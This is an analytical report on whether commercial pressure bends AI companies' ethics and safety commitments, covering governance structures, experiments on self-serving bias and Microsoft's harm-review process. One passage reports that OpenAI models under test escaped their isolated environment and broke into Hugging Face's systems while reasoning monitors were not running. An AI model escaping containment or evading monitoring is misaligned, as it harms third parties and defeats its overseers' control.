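# Do commercial incentives override AI companies' ethics commitments? How firms judge benefit and harm in practice

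## What AI companies promise and how a promise can give way

AI companies publish promises about the values they mean to follow, the uses they forbid and the tests a powerful model must pass before release. Some also write a duty to the public into their legal structure. No law enforces most of these promises, and the company usually decides for itself whether it has kept them, while earning money from the product in question. Critics therefore suspect that profit decides the hard cases. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its structure makes "mission and commercial success advance together", which would mean the two seldom conflict.

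In this dispute, a commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, even if no law enforces it. The five main kinds differ in who wrote them, who judges compliance and who can change them.

### Five kinds of commitment

AI principles are a company's general statement of the values behind its AI work. In its Charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) before OpenAI does. OpenAI wrote the Charter and can amend it. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival's values were good enough and whether it was close enough to qualify, so it is easy to imagine that none ever would. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's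 corporate structure, has asked the company to confirm that the promise still holds and to describe any preparations for keeping it.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The company writes these rules, interprets them when a customer's request is borderline, and can loosen them.

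Safety frameworks are more technical documents that set out how a company will test its strongest models and which safeguards it will apply at given levels of danger. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote and revises itself, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to satisfy a California statute, SB 53, and European rules, and that it faces penalties under SB 53 if it fails to follow this framework, which it also wrote.

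When AI companies make pledges to governments, they answer questions that others have set. The G7 countries and the OECD, for instance, invite AI developers to report how they manage risk. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) commits the company to pausing development and deployment of a model if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". Microsoft wrote the answers and decides what "sufficiently" means. Because the scheme is voluntary, the company can also revise its answers or stop giving them.

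The remaining kind of promise is a duty built into a company's legal form, which gives outsiders more leverage. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board does this balancing and, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes of such corporations generally, also chooses which benefits and harms to report.

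Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and whose special share generally lets them elect a majority of the directors. However, the trust elects only three of the seven directors directly, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The other shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

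OpenAI's version is stricter on paper. A nonprofit controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must approve any change to the mission and must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it does. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but neither side can end the agreement alone.

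The weak point in the nonprofit's oversight of OpenAI's business is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the boards as virtually identical, except that the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the nonprofit's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition requiring a second such director within a year. In September 2026, weeks before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had yet to name one.

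### Who decides that a product is harmful

Companies apply most of their commitments through a harm review, an internal process for deciding whether a product, feature or contract is acceptable. At Microsoft, product teams must tell a central Office of Responsible AI about uses that could affect someone's safety, rights or chances in life.

A review usually depends on whether the company judges its own product to be beneficial or harmful, or above or below a danger threshold. Whoever makes that judgement in effect decides which rules apply. Microsoft, for example, may deploy a model with appropriate safeguards if it rates the model low or medium risk, but a model it rates high or critical needs further review and stronger protections first.

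Companies can abuse the freedom to classify their own products, but they sometimes rate them against their own interest. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That meant Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before, and the rating required stronger safeguards.

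### What pulls on the judgement

The need for revenue is the most obvious pressure. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its sales have to grow a great deal to cover those commitments.

Investors have their own expectations. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits at 100 times the original value of their holdings, with anything above that going back to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

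Large contracts put a lot of commercial pressure on a single decision. According to Nolan, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases.

Safeguards can also slow a company down against its rivals, because they use staff, time and computing power, and a competitor may do without them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 has a computing overhead of about 20%. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, wondered in an interview with Ortutay whether American companies would "rethink some of those guardrails" as less restricted Chinese models gained ground.

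### Four forms of override

An override occurs when a commitment gives way to commercial interest. This can happen in four ways. The examples below illustrate them but do not prove a commercial motive, because carelessness or honest disagreement could produce any of the four.

A company *breaks* a promise when it leaves the text in place but does what the text rules out. Not For Private Gain makes nearly this charge against OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached that level. It then rated Astra Critical without having revised the framework since April 2025. OpenAI can reply that it had promised new safeguards two weeks before the rating, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Still, anyone can check the public order of events against the framework's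 text.

A company can rewrite a promise so that its conduct complies again, as Google did with its pledge not to build AI for weapons. It can also leave the old document up and publish a weaker one alongside it. *Not For Private Gain* interprets OpenAI's second framework, which was written to satisfy the California statute, as an example of this. The older Preparedness Framework provides for outside parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards, whereas under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

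A company can weaken a promise by interpreting it more narrowly without changing its wording. OpenAI's duty to consider only its mission applies to "safety and security issues", so its force depends on what counts as one. Not For Private Gain noted after the restructuring that the attorneys general included everything the Safety and Security Committee does. The duty's scope then depends on what reaches the committee, which leaves open whether a contract with the Pentagon would be covered. OpenAI has not said publicly how it draws the boundary. Under a narrow reading, directors could consider money when making the excluded decisions.

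A company can keep a promise's wording and meaning but *not apply it* to the case at hand. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had earlier stressed the importance of monitoring models in internal use. It has since acknowledged that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". No public evidence shows that cost or haste was the reason.

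Outsiders can point to a breach only when a company breaks a promise outright, because a breach requires a fixed text and an act that contradicts it. If the company rewrites the promise, outsiders can't compare the versions unless someone kept the old one, and small edits go unnoticed. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, needed an internet archive to discover that OpenAI had changed the label on a 2023 post from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". That edit was trivial, but a serious one could be just as hard to notice. If the company reinterprets the promise, its act agrees with its own reading, and outsiders rarely see the contract or memo that fixes that reading. If the company simply fails to apply a rule, there may be no record at all, and the public learns of a missing review only if something goes wrong or an employee talks.

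A company that revises a commitment is not necessarily acting in bad faith. Companies write safety frameworks for models that do not exist yet, so they will get some things wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework to add safeguards, at real expense. Not For Private Gain complains that this revision came too late, because the old text did not even reflect the company's current structure. A ban on revisions would have made that problem worse. It is more useful to ask whether a change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and whether the old wording was about to put the company at a disadvantage when it made the change.

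### Restraint, selective compliance and ethics washing

A company shows restraint when it gives up a gain it would have taken if not for a commitment. From outside, it is hard to establish either that the company gave up a gain or that the commitment was the reason. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that nobody pushed back. This could be restraint, or the models may not have been ready and OpenAI may have lost little by waiting. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing when and why the committee stepped in.

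A company engages in selective compliance when it keeps commitments where doing so costs little or is visible, and drops them where doing so is costly or hidden. Such a company can truthfully list many promises it has kept, but the list is poor evidence because the costly cases are the informative ones. Kreps made the same point about Anthropic's public benefit duty, telling Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

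Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or committees to win trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Harcourt (2026) notes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that the phrase follows "whitewashing" and "greenwashing". In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits it to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner worried that governments and companies had begun to treat ethics as a soft substitute for law. He gave the example of a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who insisted at a conference that the company behaved ethically, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

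According to *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the term "ethics washing" widely known in 2019. Metzinger had sat on the 52-member group that drafted the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's text of *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but also "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders companies were cultivating ethical debate to delay regulation. On that account, a company can engage in ethics washing without breaking a promise, because the debate itself delays regulation.

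Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious commitments from superficial ones. They include independent external oversight, openness about the reasons for decisions, and a stable list of standards whose selection the company can justify. Most of the commitments described above would have difficulty meeting the oversight criterion.

The vocabulary has since shifted from ethics to safety. Wilfley and colleagues searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In 2024 the company used the word seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Word counts cannot establish whether conduct changed, but anyone looking for ethics washing today should probably look at claims about safety. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) also names the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", which is dismissing ethics altogether because companies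 have misused the word. Accusations of ethics washing usually presume that someone is being insincere. But people who sincerely believe that their product is good for the world, perhaps because they profit from it, can override a commitment without any pretence.

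## Why a profitable product tends to be judged beneficial

Critics who think that profit bends even sincere judgement usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. An AI company decides for itself whether its product does more good than harm.
2. People who stand to gain from an answer lean towards it, even when they are trying to be accurate.
3. A company sees its product's benefits sooner and more clearly than the harms.
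4. Hiring, promotion and funding favour people and projects that lean the same way.
5. Competition makes caution expensive and supplies an excuse for giving it up.
6. Therefore a company will judge its profitable products beneficial more often than an impartial judge would.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because lawsuits, customers and the press also put pressure on companies, often to be cautious. It holds only if that pressure is too weak to cancel the bias towards judging a profitable product beneficial.

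### Companies as their own judges

AI companies still largely judge themselves, though less than they used to. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leading developers largely control which tests happen, who runs and pays for them, and what the public learns.

AI companies do face some outside scrutiny. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" access, although Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen. An Illinois law will require large developers to undergo independent annual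 audits from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks. California has created an official designation for independent verifiers but doesn't require AI companies to hire one. For everyday harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, the company usually judges for itself whether the product can be released.

### Self-serving judgement

The best evidence that people with a stake in a question misjudge it comes from experiments that assign the stakes at random. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran a series of these using one lawsuit, in which a plaintiff sued for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They assigned students to play plaintiff or defendant, gave both the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, and asked them to predict what a judge who had read those pages had awarded. Students earned money or points towards a grade for a close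 guess, so they gained nothing by skewing their predictions. On average, plaintiffs still predicted almost twice as much as defendants did. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the gap to selective evaluation of the information.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a later version of the experiment that tested a remedy. Forty-nine pairs of business students had 30 minutes to settle the case, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. In 26 pairs, the students read the file and bargained. The plaintiff's prediction of the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, a large gap given that the actual award was $30,560, and 35% of these pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap fell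 to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle.

Telling people about the bias had not helped in the researchers' earlier work. Participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. If the same holds inside companies, telling a product team to be objective will not help much, but making the team write out the case against its own product might.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a similar bias among 391 law students who had argued a real insider-trading case in class. More than half of those assigned to the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the other side. Most of the students had held their role for no more than 40 minutes. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Spamann points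 out that researchers can detect this kind of bias without knowing the right answer, because if random assignment makes two groups disagree, at least one must be wrong. Nobody can assign AI companies their interests at random, which is one reason the bias is much harder to demonstrate in a real harm review.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested professional auditors, who have reputations to protect, unlike students playing a part. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. An imaginary client was enough to produce this modest difference. The auditors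 also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

The same researchers tested whether people believe their own slanted figures. Paid volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately gave the experimenter their own valuation. They earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses "moral seduction"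 to mean professionals' failure to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

In the valuation experiment, some advisers earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped for future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, but having a side did. The experiment had only 56 advisers and a few dollars at stake, so it is weak evidence about people whose shares may be worth millions. If the result holds up, though, the bias comes mostly from working for one side rather than from profit in particular, and salaried reviewers with no shares and the staff of a nonprofit laboratory would have it too.

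The best comparison outside the laboratory comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and the evidence for the second as low quality. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

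The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Perhaps companies choose questions that favour their drugs, for example by picking which older drug to compare them with. They may also pay mainly for trials of drugs likely to work, which would produce part of the gap without any bias. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect. By analogy, an AI company could run technically sound safety tests and still get favourable results by choosing what to test.

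There is no equivalent evidence for AI research yet. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but did not establish how those conflicts affect the findings.

### What a company can count

Even an unbiased reviewer would have better evidence of a product's benefits than of its harms. For example, a company that sells a homework chatbot knows within hours how many students use it and within a month how many renew. If some students learn less because of it, the loss appears years later, in exam results that the company never sees, and nobody can easily trace it to one product. Part of the loss falls on the students' future employers.

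Kalkar and colleagues note that most evaluations concentrate on what text models can do and neglect how the models affect users and society. Outside evaluators have also complained that developers restrict access to information about these effects. The imbalance is smaller for the dangers that safety frameworks name, such as help with cyberattacks, because companies do test for those. However, companies have a reason not to find a danger if the resulting rating would require expensive safeguards.

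Revenue is itself evidence of benefit, because people who keep paying for a product presumably value it at more than its price. They also know their own needs better than a reviewer does. Revenue understates what users gain, since many would have paid more and users of free versions pay nothing. A company that looked only at its accounts could therefore underestimate the good it does as well as the harm.

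This reply seems right but incomplete, because payment reflects only the buyer's opinion and leaves out everyone else the product affects. Payment is also poor evidence of benefit when buyers cannot assess what they are getting. A student, for example, may struggle to notice that the homework tool has stopped them learning. Some benefits are as diffuse and slow as the harms, such as a drug that chemists discover with a model's help. But a company has a commercial reason to look for such benefits and publicise them, and seldom has a similar reason to look for diffuse harms.

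### Who stays and what gets proposed

People who think a product is harmful are less likely to apply to the company that makes it, and more likely to leave if they already work there. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) studied this kind of sorting with surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative data. It found that work people regard as immoral pays more, and that in the laboratory such work attracted those who were more willing to behave immorally. A similar process could affect AI companies even if their employees are no worse than anyone else. If people who admire a product join and people who doubt it go elsewhere, the remaining staff will sincerely agree with one another, and a reviewer will hear few objections from colleagues.

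Leaders also go through a filter, because investors back founders who promise growth and boards tend to promote executives whose products sell. So do projects, because companies rarely spend months building something nobody expects to succeed. The proposals that reach a harm review therefore already have a team, a budget and an optimistic forecast. When a company chooses the proposals that look most promising, it also favours those whose promise someone has overestimated, even if the errors in the estimates were random.

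Selection sometimes favors caution. Some people join AI companies because they are worried about the technology and want to make it safer. The wage premium that Schneider and colleagues found also means that a company with a bad reputation must pay its staff more, which gives it a commercial reason to improve that reputation. It can do so by behaving well, but ethics washing is sometimes cheaper.

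### "A rival would do it anyway"

Competition also pressures companies to approve products, and some of that pressure falls on reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes developers pushing their safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. Competition also gives companies an excuse, because they can argue that refusing to sell a product would achieve nothing if a competitor would sell the same thing.

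Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), tested how much the excuse that "someone else would do it anyway" affects behavior. Participants could make money by trading, but each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version of the market, each person could trade only a single unit, so refusing usually reduced the total harm. In another, any trader could supply the entire market, so refusing changed nothing. Only 16% of participants in the single-unit market tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, but 83% did in the other market. People who believed that others were trading also traded more themselves.

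On average, the participants rated trading about equally inappropriate in every version of the market, so they had not talked themselves into thinking the trades were fine. Competition can therefore lead people to act against their own standards without making them judge the product beneficial.

How far the result applies to AI depends on how easily other companies could build the same product. A company that makes a simple companion chatbot is in something like the market where refusal changes nothing, since many others could build one from freely available models. A company with one of the three or four strongest models is in a different position, because if it holds back a new capability, it may be months before anyone else offers it.

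Other experiments give weaker evidence that competition in general worsens moral behaviour. In an earlier, much-cited study, 45.9% of people deciding alone were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% of people in a market, but later researchers found that the difference disappeared when people deciding alone also made the choice repeatedly. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design a test, then ran all of the tests, with 18,123 participants in total. Competition made behaviour very slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. Results varied widely between designs, and a few showed the opposite effect. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear effect.

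The excuse that a rival would release the product anyway is sometimes a good argument. If the rival really would release it just as soon and with fewer safeguards, a careful company may reduce harm by releasing it first. But every company in a market can reason this way at once, and each can cite the others as proof. The reasoning also leads harm reviewers to compare the company's version with a rival's instead of comparing a world with the product to a world without it. Almost anything can pass a comparison with a rival's version. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments suggesting that people rely on the excuse less when there is a clear social norm against the conduct. A promise shared across the industry might supply such a norm, but only if it is clear.

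### Pressures towards caution

Commercial interest doesn't always favour releasing a product. A scandal can drive away users, and a lawsuit can cost more than the product earned. Banks, hospitals and government agencies want suppliers they can trust, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that developers who pass rigorous audits can win such customers. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harms from their policies, which gives businesses another reason to ask how safe a model is.

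These incentives only work if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of adverse selection when they can't. A careful developer has to pay for its safety work, so a less careful one can make the same claims, spend less and undercut it on price. Companies can then profit from claiming to be safe, whether or not they have done the work.

Moore and colleagues argue that the threat of legal penalties does little against a bias that people don't know they have. Penalties are also distant and uncertain, whereas an auditor deals with the client every week and never meets the investors who would lose money. An AI product manager is in much the same position, with a launch date next month and possible victims who are strangers. Reputation and liability probably do restrain companies when a harm is sudden, visible and easy to trace. They do much less about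 slow, scattered harms, which are also missing from the company's own figures, so this is where its judgment is likely to be most biased in the product's favour.

### How a small lean changes approvals

Google's *AI Principles* commit the company to developing and deploying AI where "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and the 2018 version set almost the same test. A hypothetical company might apply such a rule to a large number of projects that, unknown to anyone, do exactly as much harm as good. Its reviewers estimate each project's net benefit, and their errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, so they overestimate as often as they underestimate. If a project counts as "substantially" beneficial when its estimate is at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the errors spread) above zero, 16% of these projects will pass by luck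 alone.

If every estimate is too high by half a standard deviation, a project needs only half a standard deviation of luck to pass, and 31% of projects do. Approvals nearly double even though no reviewer has lied, and someone looking at a single case probably wouldn't notice anything wrong.

The general formula for the chance of approval is 1 − Φ(1 − *m* − *b*). Here *m* is the project's true net benefit and *b* is the bias, both in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*. It gives the following results:

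| True net benefit (standard deviations) | Approved without bias | Approved with a bias of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| −1 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 16% | 31% |
| +1 | 50% | 69% |
| +2 | 84% | 93% |

A biased company still refuses nearly all plainly harmful projects, so a record of real refusals doesn't rule out bias. Most of the extra bad approvals that bias causes are borderline cases, unless the company proposes a great many plainly harmful projects.

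The shift of half a standard deviation is only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured the true figure inside an AI company, but the experiments give a rough idea of its size. In this model, the auditors' approval rates of 21% and 29% correspond to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would raise approvals of worthless projects from 16% to 23%. The law students' predictions imply a shift of more than 0.8 standard deviations, but that is the gap between two opposing sides, and each side may have leaned by only half that much. Real reviewers have more time and better data than these participants had, but also far more at stake. The evidence is therefore much better for the direction of the bias than for its size.

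Adding reviewers helps less when they share a bias. If four reviewers make independent errors and the company averages their estimates, the spread of the errors halves, and only 2.3% of worthless projects pass. If all four also overestimate by half a standard deviation, 16% pass, the same share as with a single unbiased reviewer. Averaging reduces errors that differ between people but not errors they share, and colleagues whom the company selected for their enthusiasm tend to err in the same direction.

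A company that suspected its reviewers of bias could require a higher estimate of benefit before approving a project. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation would exactly offset a bias of that size. But refusing a useful product harms the people who would have used it, and under the original rule the company already rejects half of the projects whose true benefit is one standard deviation above zero. With the higher threshold, it would reject 69% of those projects if its reviewers turned out to be unbiased.

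## How companies review harm: Microsoft's sensitive uses process

If commercial interest bends a company's judgement, it should do so mainly in harm reviews, where staff decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Most large AI companies have such reviews. Google reviews AI products before launch, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta staff approve the rules for its chatbots. Microsoft has described its sensitive uses process in unusual detail. It has also had to defend two difficult decisions in public, one about police in California and one about the Israeli military.

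### One request, step by step

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training guide for other businesses, describes how the process handled a real request. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

A review starts only if an employee notices that a project might be sensitive. Microsoft trains its sales staff as well as its engineers to look for three triggers, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives in their current form. A project needs review if its use could:

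- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly.

Microsoft's sensitive uses process covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a team can't avoid review by saying its product has a harmless purpose.

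An employee entered the agency's three uses in a central intake tool, which sent them to a Responsible AI Champ. Champs work in Microsoft's divisions, where they explain the company's AI policies to colleagues and connect them with the central staff. The Champ worked with the Office of Responsible AI and the team handling the customer to establish the facts. They then followed a guided assessment of how the system would affect individuals and society.

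The Champ also checks whether Microsoft has already decided a similar case. If it has, the Champ can use the earlier guidance to resolve the new one. This saves time and keeps decisions consistent, but it can also repeat a mistaken approval. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ escalates it. At the time of the police request, the next level was a working group of the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI ethics. Above it were the full committee and then the senior leadership team, which decided novel, high-impact cases. The executives on that team were also responsible for the company's revenue.

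The working group treated the three uses separately. It would not support face recognition at traffic stops, because the technology was not mature enough to prevent harm when it made mistakes. It allowed a trial inside prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before extending the system to anything else. A review can thus end in a refusal, a narrower project or an approval with conditions, and the last seems to be the usual result.

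The guide is undated, and Microsoft has since changed the structure. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, which consults a panel of specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security. The team issues requirements that often go beyond Microsoft's general rules for AI products. A Responsible AI Council of senior executives meets every quarter to oversee the whole programme. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president for AI, lead the council.

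Microsoft prohibits some uses outright, so they no longer go to review. It expanded its list of these "restricted uses" when the European Union's AI Act banned certain practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), which are now decided by law rather than by the company's judgement.

Products that use generative AI also go through a separate review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions about their own product, and software uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. A team trying to meet a launch date therefore has a reason to give answers that lead to fewer requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to make sure the resulting assessments fit the product.

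### What the published figures leave out

Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive uses cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) or similar autonomy. Reviews of generative AI products grew from more than 1,300 in 2024 to nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026.

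These figures show that the process handles many cases, but not how often it blocks one. Microsoft's description of the programme leaves out how many cases it refused, how many teams withdrew, and how much revenue it gave up. Microsoft reports that nearly 30% of the 450 cases were custom systems for particular customers, and that 21% of those were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. It gives no equivalent figure for police forces or armies, where a refusal would be most likely to cost it a large contract.

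The two reports do describe some reviews at length. One covers Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report. The reviewers' requirements led the product team to leave the feature off by default and have a radiologist approve every draft. Over 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports before a wider release. For Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's chatbot, the team built a mechanism that blocks output that strays too far from the approved voices, to keep the product from imitating a real person.

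Microsoft gives a similar account of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings on a user's behalf. The agent refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance, and it must get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user's first instruction gave permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March 2026 and to everyone in June. In May, Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records, to a limited group of American adults after more than 250 clinicians had helped test it.

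All four products reached users, as one would expect from examples that a company picks for its own report. They are still good evidence that the review changes products, because several of these safeguards make a product slower or less convenient to use. But they are poor evidence about whether Microsoft would give up a profitable product, because a refusal loses the whole sale, while adding a condition usually takes some engineering time and makes the product a little less convenient.

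A refusal rate would help show whether commercial pressure affects reviews, but it would not be enough. Reviewers can often redesign a project instead of refusing it, so a low rate could mean that they are lenient or that they are good at fixing projects. Sales staff also learn which requests are hopeless and stop submitting them, which lowers the rate. It would be more useful to compare the refusal rate for cases with a lot of money at stake with the rate for cases with little.

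### Limits on face and emotion recognition

Smith described what may be the same police request at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. According to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2019), a California law enforcement agency wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. "Anytime they pulled anyone over, they wanted to run a face scan," Smith said. Microsoft concluded that officers would wrongly hold women and minorities more often than other people because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. According to GeekWire, Microsoft also refused to let a foreign city use the technology on cameras in public spaces but was willing to supply an American prison.

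The training guide doesn't mention California, but traffic stops and a prison appear in both accounts. If the two accounts describe the same case, they differ on how it ended. Smith said Microsoft turned the agency down, while in the guide Microsoft explained the problems and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario". A company could count that outcome as a refusal or as a withdrawal, so even a published refusal rate would depend on how the company classified such cases.

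Microsoft does seem to have given up a sale because of its review, and nobody outside the company had forced it to. But the size of the contract isn't public, and Microsoft had commercial reasons to refuse. A product that led police to detain innocent people would have brought lawsuits and bad publicity. Microsoft was also campaigning for regulation of face recognition at the time, and a story about a refused sale helped that campaign. The case is therefore some evidence of restraint, but not a strong test of it.

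In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Microsoft turned its case-by-case caution into a public commitment. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reports that Smith promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on it "grounded in human rights". IBM had left the market earlier that week, and Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before, so keeping the promise put Microsoft at less of a disadvantage against two of its main rivals. But Microsoft tied the promise to a law rather than a date, so it would not simply expire once public attention had moved on. The wording covers police departments in the United States and doesn't mention prisons, federal agencies or police forces abroad.

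In June 2022, Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, announced that the company would withdraw features that claimed to detect people's emotions from their faces. She pointed out that scientists disagree about what emotions are and whether expressions reliably reveal them. Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed a person's age or gender, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It kept the right to use these features in accessibility tools, such as an app that describes the world to blind people.

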